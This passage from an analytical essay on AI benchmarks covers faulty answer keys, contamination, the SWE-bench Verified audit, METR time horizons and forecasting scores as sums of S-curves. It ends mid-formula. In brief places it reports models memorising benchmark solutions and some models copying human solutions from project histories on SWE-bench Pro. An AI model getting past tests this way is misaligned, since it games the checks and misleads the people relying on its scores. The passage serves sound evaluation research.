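Most of the difference between the columns probably comes from the tasks, since producing an animation is much harder than moving a meeting. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the gain on WorkBench was only 1.5 points, while the success rate on the freelance projects almost doubled. In log-odds the two gains are similar, about 0.5 and 0.7. The WorkBench figure is very uncertain because so few failures were left, but there is no sign in this comparison that models were improving more slowly on the harder projects than on the office tasks.

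## Failures caused by the test

Faulty test items, such as those with a wrong answer key, stay faulty however good the models become. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so faulty items make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

Suppose 3 of a benchmark's 100 items are faulty and every model fails them:

| Score | All failures | Real failures | Failures on faulty items | Faulty share |
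|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| 80 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 15% |
| 95 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |

If a fraction $f$ of the items is faulty and a model scores $S$, faulty items make up $f/(1-S)$ of its failures. No model can score above $1-f$, which is 97% here.

Progress near this ceiling looks slower than it is. When a score rises from 80 to 95, total failures fall by 75%, but real failures fall by 88%. A class with many faulty items can seem to show no progress even if models answer all its sound items correctly.

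A test's ceiling, the highest score a model could achieve on it, is usually unknown. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, and got 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (80.8%) and 34.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview (93.9%). The reader had never published the method because, without a known ceiling, the results "could really be anything".

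### Correcting an answer key

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked it in two stages. First, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately, and several AI models attempted the question eight times. Internal reviewers used this evidence to pass 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, and reviewers approved final versions of 1,143. The remaining 689 questions are still uncertain.

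One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. It asked for the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The answer key had "less than 1" because of rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

The table compares five of the models on the original and corrected versions. "Corrected questions" are those whose wording or answer changed. All results are for questions without images.

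| Model | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after | All questions, before | All questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 25% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 48% | 30% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 39% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 40% | 48% |

Accuracy rose by about 30 to 40 points on the corrected questions and by 8 to 12 points overall. The ratio of the two gains implies that about a quarter of the questions had a fault that affected scoring. For GPT-5.2, the corrections removed about 15% of all failures without any change to the model.

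Some subjects had more faults than others. Accuracy rose the most in physics and in biology and medicine, where it had been particularly low. A breakdown of the original results by subject would have made the models look weak in these fields.

The size of the gain may not be typical of faulty questions, because models helped find and repair these ones. GPT-5.2 answered 52% of the corrected questions correctly, but about 40% of the unchanged ones. Reviewers probably notice a wrong answer key most easily when several models agree on a different answer, so they are more likely to correct questions that models can solve. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which may still be faulty.

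### Items that no model solves

HLE is an extreme case because its questions are at the limit of what experts can check. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from five companies on each of 23,250 items from 18 widely used benchmarks that combine pictures and text. Average accuracy exceeded 90% on 49.7% of the items, so about half of them could hardly separate the models.

Manual checks of the 695 items that none of the 12 models solved found that about 193 (27.8%) were defective. These defective items make up less than 1% of the whole pool. Some had a wrong answer key, some were ambiguous, and on others the grader rejected correct answers written in a different form, such as numbers rounded differently.

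Still, most of the unsolved items seem to be sound, so Anthropic's advice that repeated failure usually means a faulty item would have been wrong for most of them.

The true number of defects may be higher, because people checked only items that models had labelled faulty. Yuan and colleagues first used simple rules to flag suspicious items, such as those where most answers agreed with each other but not with the key. Five models then assessed each flagged item twice, the second time with access to all the first verdicts. Human reviewers checked the items that at least three of the five models labelled faulty.

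This process removed 1,569 items. At most about one in eight of them were items that every model had failed, so an audit limited to unsolved items would have missed most of the faults.

### Badly written and leaked questions

A fault can change an item's estimated difficulty without making the item impossible. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators follow when writing exam questions, such as using clear wording and having exactly one best answer. Ten models then answered the questions.

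Accuracy averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 84% on the rest. The flawed questions had lower accuracy in all 11 benchmarks that allowed a comparison; in the twelfth, HellaSwag, every question broke at least two rules. The flawed questions also had higher difficulty estimates under item response theory, so a "hard" band probably contains a disproportionate number of them. These differences don't prove that bad writing caused the failures, since complicated questions are harder both to answer and to word well.

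The badly written questions also had higher discrimination, meaning that they separated strong models from weak ones more sharply. Pure noise would have lowered discrimination. The effect is probably because stronger models are better at guessing what an unclear question means. If so, progress on these questions is real, but some of it is in a skill the benchmark was not meant to test. Removing the badly written questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first among the ten models.

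Questions that appear online had lower estimated difficulty and lower discrimination, as expected if models had memorized some of them. The evidence is much weaker than for bad writing. Accuracy was higher on the online questions in only 4 of the 12 benchmarks, though these included MMLU, at 85% compared with 75%. Results from the search for online copies matched those of human checkers on only 71% of a validation sample, and the search missed many copies that the checkers had found, so the "clean" questions probably include leaked ones.

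### How contamination makes failures seem fixed

Leaked test items can account for a model's entire gain on a test. Suppose an old model solves 40 of 100 programming tasks. Its successor has memorized the solutions to half of the tasks but is otherwise no better. It solves those 50 and 20 of the other 50, for a score of 70. Failures have fallen by half, from 60 to 30, but the new model would still solve only 40% of new tasks of the same kind.

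Faulty items can help detect leaked answers, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer key without having seen it. In *HLE-Verified*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.8 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the faulty questions in their original form, but only 2.0 points higher after the questions were corrected. Leaked answers could explain the larger gain on the original versions. But some of these questions were only ambiguous, and Opus 4.6 may have been better at guessing what their writers meant. A difference this small could also be chance.

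### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February audit that found both faulty tests and memorized solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

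In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct solutions. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a solution that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmers had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

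The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 found them difficult. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests probably don't reject correct solutions often, but some may accept bad ones.

To look for memorized solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task over 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the solutions, and for the strongest cases a judge model checked that it had not given too much away. All three models remembered details of some tasks:

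- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 received the ID and a fragment of a description and reproduced the fix, including a condition about passwords that the fragment didn't mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. This example is weaker, because the fix deletes that comment. Any agent working on the task can read it in the existing code, so Opus 4.5 may have remembered the project and not the fix.

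GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. This is good evidence that memory sometimes lets a model pass a task it would otherwise fail. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were memorized, so readers can't subtract their effect from a score.

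The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have a strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better. But OpenAI's own model is among the examples of contamination, and others can easily check the faults in the tests.

### What a score of 97% means

By September, six models had passed most of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had found faulty and described as extremely difficult or impossible. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% in the runs by Vals AI and failed only 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were faulty, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Five other models, from four companies, scored above 95%, so each must have passed at least 59. In February, the faulty tasks had seemed to explain why progress had slowed, because a score of 80.9% leaves about 96 failures.

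These passes could account for a large part of the recent gain. Opus 5 solved 103 more tasks than Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 passed 31 of the faulty tasks, the same number of near-impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved, then at least 36 of the 103 would come from tasks with faulty tests. OpenAI doesn't list these tasks by repair time, so it isn't clear how much they contributed to the rapid improvement on tasks that take one to four hours.

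When a model passes a task that seems impossible, it may have remembered the solution. It may instead have worked out an unstated detail from the surrounding code, a skill that human developers also need. The reviewers may have been too strict in judging the task impossible, or someone may have repaired the test since the audit. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's developers have fixed many technical problems over time.

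Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview is evidence against memorization as the main explanation. The online summary *SWE-bench* describes how a Claude model looked for signs of memorization and gave scores from 0 to 1. Anthropic then recalculated the pass rates with stricter and looser limits on these scores. *Section 6*, a companion page, reports that the pass rates stayed stable and Mythos Preview remained ahead at every limit. But this method can miss memorization when a model remembers the idea of a fix but writes it in its own words. The analysis also covers an earlier model than Opus 5.

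A score of 97% shows that Opus 5 can produce code that passes nearly all of these tests. The evidence doesn't show how many of the passes depended on memory, or how many new repairs of the same kind Opus 5 would complete. The 15 remaining failures reveal little about its weaknesses until someone checks whether faulty tests caused them. An evaluator could separate memory from inference by measuring how often the same models correctly guess unstated details in private projects.

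### Checks to make before trusting a breakdown

When a benchmark changes, an evaluator should first rescore at least one old model on the new version, as Styles and Miller did with GPT-4 on WorkBench. For example, Opus 4.5 scored 30.0% on the original HLE and 38.8% on the corrected version, where Opus 4.6 scored 46.8%. Of the 16.8 points between 30.0% and 46.8%, the correction accounts for 8.8 and the newer model for 8.0.

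The new version also needs checking, because repairs can add faults. MMLU-Pro makes MMLU harder with additional wrong options written by language models. According to Balepur and colleagues, the share of questions with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. For one question about a change in atomic number, the answer was "zero", and a model had added "does not change" as a supposedly wrong option.

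The next step is to audit the items that no model solves. Comparing several models shortens the list. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved every task estimated to take an hour or more, so any task that is impossible to pass must be among the shorter ones.

An audit should also include some items that models pass, since tests that are too lenient can make failures look fixed when they aren't. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, found this fault in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in February as a replacement benchmark. A program flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34% of the public set. For 9.4% of the benchmark, their most common complaint was that the tests let incomplete solutions pass.

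Auditors can disagree about what counts as broken. A parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, fewer than the engineers' 249, and the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. The best models had already reached 80.3% when OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, so they must have passed some of the tasks that the engineers considered broken, as models did on SWE-bench Verified.

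An evaluator can detect contamination by comparing results on public and private items, as METR has done with tasks of different lengths. A single model's scores aren't enough, because the private items may be harder. Comparing the gains from an old model to a new one is more informative. If success rises from 40% to 70% on public tasks but only from 35% to 37% on private ones, most of the public gain probably won't carry over to new work.

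Newly written variants of public items can serve the same purpose. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original questions in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, and 85.1% on new variants, so memorization probably didn't raise its original score much. Anthropic left out another image benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and new variants of equal difficulty were hard to write.

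Finally, the harness should stay the same for both models. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple command-line harness and 76.4% with OpenAI's own Codex. Scores also rose significantly when Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026. Epoch AI retested the most important models and now shows only results from the new version by default.

A fixed harness can still let models find the answers. To prevent this, Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied solutions from project histories on SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company had dropped the benchmark from its rankings before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of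 it.

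## Task length as a measure of difficulty

The repair times on SWE-bench Verified are developers' estimates. METR has timed people on its own tasks, and uses the results to express a model's ability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can handle. Models usually finish several times faster than people do, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't work for two hours.

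### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Working out how to convert data from one format to another and writing a program to do it takes 56 minutes. The longest take up to 30 hours.

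First, skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each model then attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, a computer fits a curve to each model's results:

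$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the AI model's 50% horizon and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the one-parameter IRT model with task length in place of estimated difficulty, except that each AI model has its own slope.

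### What the slope does

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, the average slope on these tasks is about 0.6. Each doubling of task length then lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. This table shows what the curve predicts for two models with that slope:

| Task length | Horizon of 1 hour | Horizon of 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 65% |
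| 2 hours | 35% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 23% |

Doubling the horizon adds 9 percentage points to the success rate on both the 15-minute and the eight-hour tasks. That removes 39% of the failures on the 15-minute tasks but only 10% on the eight-hour tasks, because any uniform rise in log-odds removes a larger share of failures on easier tasks.

The slope also determines the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. Odds of four to one are a log-odds of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the task has to be $1.39/0.6 \approx 2.3$ doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Since $2^{2.3} \approx 5$, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes for a model with a two-hour 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% ones.

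Anyone who repeats this calculation has to check the base of the logarithm. METR also publishes the formula

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which assumes natural logarithms. A slope of 0.6 per doubling is $0.6/\ln 2 \approx 0.87$ on that scale, and gives a fifth as before. Putting 0.6 straight into the formula gives a tenth, which is wrong by a factor of two.

A 50% chance of success means something between solving half the tasks every time and solving every task half the time, according to METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5, for example, has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

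### Short tasks can shorten the horizon

In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much the easiest tasks affect the time horizon. It replaced every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although the new record is strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

The slope explains both changes. Suppose the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of completing a one-minute task, and the model fails. The fitting error for each result is the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it, so this failure adds $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ to the total error. It would have added only 2.3 if the curve had given a 90% chance of success. A few careless failures on very easy tasks therefore make the best-fitting curve flatter, which lowers the predicted chance of success on easy tasks.

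A flatter curve falls below 80% success sooner and reaches 50% later. Failures on very long tasks would normally limit how far the curve stays high, but the suite had no tasks over 30 hours. Once the failures on short tasks are gone, the curve can be steep again. The slope implied by the published horizons rose from about 0.4 to about 0.65 per doubling of task length. The new curve predicts less success on tasks longer than about five and a half hours, although no result on those tasks had changed.

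METR saw a large drop only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the suite. Weaker models failed enough long tasks to keep the curve from moving much. But for a model near the end of the suite, an update that fixed only careless mistakes on short tasks could make the model look worse. Its success rate on long tasks is a better measure of whether it improved at them.

METR had made a mistake with a similar effect. Until March 2026, its software included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

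### Other curves

METR tried 11 alternatives to the logistic curve on the same data. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

To compare the curves, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and used the rest to predict the results on it. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models gave the best predictions. This makes sense because a handful of odd failures can strongly affect an individual model's slope. METR's figures imply that the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

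That is well within the margin of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### Five public tasks and five hours of horizon

About 15% of the suite's 228 tasks are public. When METR excluded them, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

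Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning tasks that require the model to improve a measurable result, such as the speed of a program. The suite contains five of these tasks. Opus 4.5 failed four of them at least some of the time, with success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6 solved three of those four every time and the other in 86% of attempts.

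Contamination could explain the difference, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other optimization tasks. The comparison can't separate contamination from skill at optimization, because all five RE-Bench tasks are public and there is no private set of the same kind. Either way, almost five hours of the horizon depended on one narrow class of tasks, and a user whose work contains no such tasks has more reason to use the lower figure.

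### The 14-task criticism

The December 2025 LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* makes a more general complaint about the small number of tasks. The leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four that year, a range that included only 14 of METR's tasks. The tasks' topics were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, even if it chose that training for other reasons.

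A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, which would suggest a horizon of well over an hour. But it solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours long, and its fitted horizon was 59 minutes. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests, without direct evidence, that Anthropic may have been cautious about training on cybersecurity, in which case these failures would be due more to company policy than to task length.

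The post also argues that the exponential growth in horizons follows almost automatically from choosing a logistic curve. A METR employee replied that other curves, including a deliberately crude one, give the same trend. In this account, growth is exponential because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of length and the models' raw scores on them rise at a roughly constant rate. A researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper disagreed with parts of the post, but agreed that the limited number and range of tasks is one of the main reasons to be careful with the measure.

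Another dispute was about how well task length predicts success. Length explains 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates across the whole original suite, but a reader found that this drops to 51% without the 66 very short tasks. A METR researcher answered that narrowing the range of lengths always lowers this figure. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain none of the variation, even if longer tasks really are harder. This is correct, and it is a good defense of the long-run trend. But very short tasks no longer separate models, and among the tasks that do, length leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

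### Horizons from accuracy alone

One test in the post uses only each model's overall accuracy and the list of task lengths. It assumes a slope of 0.7 for every model and recovers the same exponential trend. Because the test uses no results for individual tasks, a model "could be wrong on the short ones, and right on the long ones" without changing the result.

The mathematics of the fit explains why this works. Write $y_i$ for a model's success rate on task $i$, $p_i$ for the rate the curve predicts and $w_i$ for the weight of the task (METR gives less weight to tasks with many near-duplicates). The best-fitting curve satisfies two equations:

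$$\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - p_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i\,(y_i - p_i)\log_2 t_i = 0.$$

The first equation requires the predicted overall score to equal the actual one. The second keeps the curve from predicting scores that are too high on short tasks and too low on long ones, or the reverse. If the slope is fixed in advance, only the first equation remains, and two models with the same weighted score get the same horizon no matter which tasks they solved.

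Fitting a slope for each model in the second equation recovers some information about which tasks failed, but in practice not much. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons from overall scores, with the slope set to 0.6. The results were usually within 25% of the full estimates and always within a factor of two.

A longer time horizon, like a higher score, doesn't show which failures a new model fixed. It measures progress in a unit that people understand, but that unit can make the same progress look very different. A reader in the thread pointed out that Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and o3 scored about 75%, 70% and 66%. Opus 4.5's horizon, however, is roughly twice GPT-5's and three times o3's.

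To find out what had changed, Kwa and colleagues read about 30 failed runs each from an early version of GPT-4 and from o1. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its 31 failed runs, and o1 did so in only 2 of 32. The number of runs abandoned too early rose from 8 to 16. That rise is hard to interpret because these are samples of each model's failures and o1 failed fewer tasks, but repeated actions clearly became rarer.

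### Are equal multiples equal steps?

A chart of time horizons treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They let difficulty be any curve that never falls as task length increases, instead of a straight line in the logarithm:

$$\text{log-odds of success} = \alpha_m - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

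Here $\alpha_m$ is the ability of model $m$, and the data determine the shape of $f$. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For a model, a 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

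Their curves predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's straight line did, and most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. These are mainly older models, so the finding affects the history of the trend more than today's estimates. It also means that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes in this suite could reasonably be grouped into one difficulty band, and that splitting the band further by length would add little.

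Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result. If the curve's probabilities were right for each task and the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Task length therefore leaves out much of what makes a particular task easy or hard for a model.

The task lengths are rough. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high, since some tasks top the list only because the people who tried them happened to be slow. METR's attempt to correct for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR considers the correction very uncertain.

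Errors of this kind affect the trend much less than they affect individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR doesn't do, raised individual horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

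Task length also depends on who is timed. In a small experiment with real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by someone who knows the project.

### Different fields, similar rates

In a July 2025 study, METR applied the method to nine other benchmarks. On software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR puts computer use about two years behind the other fields. At one doubling every four months, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which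 is within the 40-to-100-fold range.

A single kind of error may have caused much of this gap. Developers of OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, examined 550 failures and found that more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place. An agent that plans every step correctly but misses the button gets no credit, so better clicking might lengthen the horizon quickly. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying text, so clicking is probably not the full explanation.

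Growth rates differed between fields. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system is the driving time it has an even chance of completing without the driver taking over, and it doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, though it had few fields with short horizons to examine. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores and had to assume the slope, which can produce large errors.

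In some fields, task length is a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results gives a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this is a poor measure of the model's ability because a question about a long video may need only a few seconds of it. On the freelance programming benchmark SWE-Lancer, o1's success was not significantly related to the price of the job. On GPQA Diamond, the best models did about as well on questions that take experts a long time as on those experts answer quickly. Similarly, repair time stopped predicting failures among the top scorers on SWE-bench Verified.

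### Untidy tasks

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks the result, which much real work lacks. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But success improved at similar rates in the tidier and messier groups, and the messier group showed no plateau.

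This is direct evidence against the idea that progress removes only tidy failures, but the data end in early 2025, and even the messier tasks were graded automatically. Figures from inside AI companies suggest a larger difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on companies' own research work with estimates based on METR's chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts these internal horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

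A gap in horizon length fits the 2025 findings. But Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend predicts, which would contradict the similar growth rates in the 2025 paper. The period is short, however, and the growth figures come from one company. The METR figures are also converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so conversion errors could account for part of the gap.

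### The current suite

METR has replaced its tasks twice as models caught up with them. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to the suite of 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new time horizon estimates were within the old margins of error, but the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so the change of tasks alone made progress look about a fifth faster. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

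*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the next update on November 20, two weeks after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The new suite has much longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Most of the human times are estimates, because timing skilled people for a week or more on each task is expensive. The errors that METR studied in March therefore matter more for these horizons than for the old ones.

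The update also tests judgment with tasks that have no automatic grader. In one, models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The researchers' ratings show progress on the first task that a count of useful designs would not show. A year earlier, they rated every model "clearly below the bar", and they now rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few judgment tasks to estimate a rate of improvement, and nobody can place them on the same scale as the programming tasks without reliable data on how long they take people.

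## Forecasting from the parts of a score

A forecaster who extends the trend of an overall score assumes that the remaining failures will disappear at about the same pace as the earlier ones. If models improve on some types of items years later than on others, the forecast can be badly wrong even when they improve at a steady rate.

### A total as a sum of S-curves

Success on a class of items usually starts near zero, rises quickly through the middle and levels off near 100%. If class $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the items, the benchmark's score at time $t$ is

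$$S(t) = \sum_k w_k\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{t-m_k}{s}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from item response theory. The midpoint $m_k$ is the date at which models solve half of the class. The scale $s$ sets the length of the rise, and going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 times $s$.

Suppose a benchmark has 40% easy, 50% medium and 10% hard items, with midpoints at years 0, 1 and 4 and a scale of 0.4 years. Each class then takes about 21 months to go from 10% to 90%. Real progress is about this fast. On METR's tasks, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.6 each time task length doubles, so a horizon that doubles every four months raises them by 1.8 a year, which corresponds to a scale of 0.56 years.

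| Year | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Total if the hard midpoint is year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8% | 0% | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 92% | 50% | 0.1% | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 99% | 92% | 0.7% | 86 | 86 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 8% | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 100% | 99.9% | 50% | 95 | 90 |

In one case models will solve half of the hard items at year 4, and in the other at year 10. At year 2 the totals differ by 0.07 points. With 500 items, the standard error of a score of 86 is about 1.6 points, so nobody could tell the two cases apart. Even at year 3 the totals differ by only 0.8 points.

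The pass rate on the hard items gives an earlier warning. With 50 hard items, a model at year 3 should pass about four if the midpoint is year 4, and none if it is year 10. Until the pass rate on these items starts to rise, though, it is no more informative than the total score.

### Straight lines, plateaus and jumps

A sum of S-curves can look like a straight line. If five error classes of equal size each follow an S-curve, with midpoints one year apart, the total score at those midpoints is 12, 30, 50, 70 and 88, a rise of about 20 points a year through the middle. The line is straight because the midpoints are evenly spaced. A forecaster who extends it assumes that there is another class and that its midpoint is also one year away.

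The total score stalls when the midpoints are far apart. With the hard midpoint at year 10, the score stays at about 90 from year 3 to year 8, then gains 8.5 points between years 9 and 11. The models keep improving during the plateau. Their log-odds of passing the hard items rise by 2.5 every year, but start so low that the models still pass almost none. Faulty items can produce the same plateau, but models never reach the midpoint on those items.

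The score jumps when many items have the same midpoint. If all three classes reached their midpoints at year 1, the score would rise from 8 at year 0 to 92 at year 2. A shared obstacle, such as the malformed tool calls that used to stop agents on WorkBench regardless of the task, can cause this.

### Three ways to make the forecast

A forecaster at year 2 would have seen scores of 24, 62 and 86. The simplest method is to fit a single S-curve to the total score, using a straight line through the log-odds of the three scores. This predicts 97 for year 3 and 99 for year 4, but the true scores are 90 and 95. For year 3, the forecast is therefore 3 failures per 100 items, while the true number is 10.

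Fitting a curve to each class avoids this mistake. The model will pass almost all the easy and medium items by year 3, so the forecaster can predict a score of about 90 and say that anything higher depends on the hard items. But there is a 70% chance that the model will have passed none of the 50 hard items by year 2, in which case the forecaster can't fit a curve to that class.

The remaining method is to forecast a common ability and work out each class from its difficulty. If ability starts at $\theta_0$ and rises by $g$ a year, a class of difficulty $b_k$ has its midpoint at

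$$m_k = \frac{b_k-\theta_0}{g},$$

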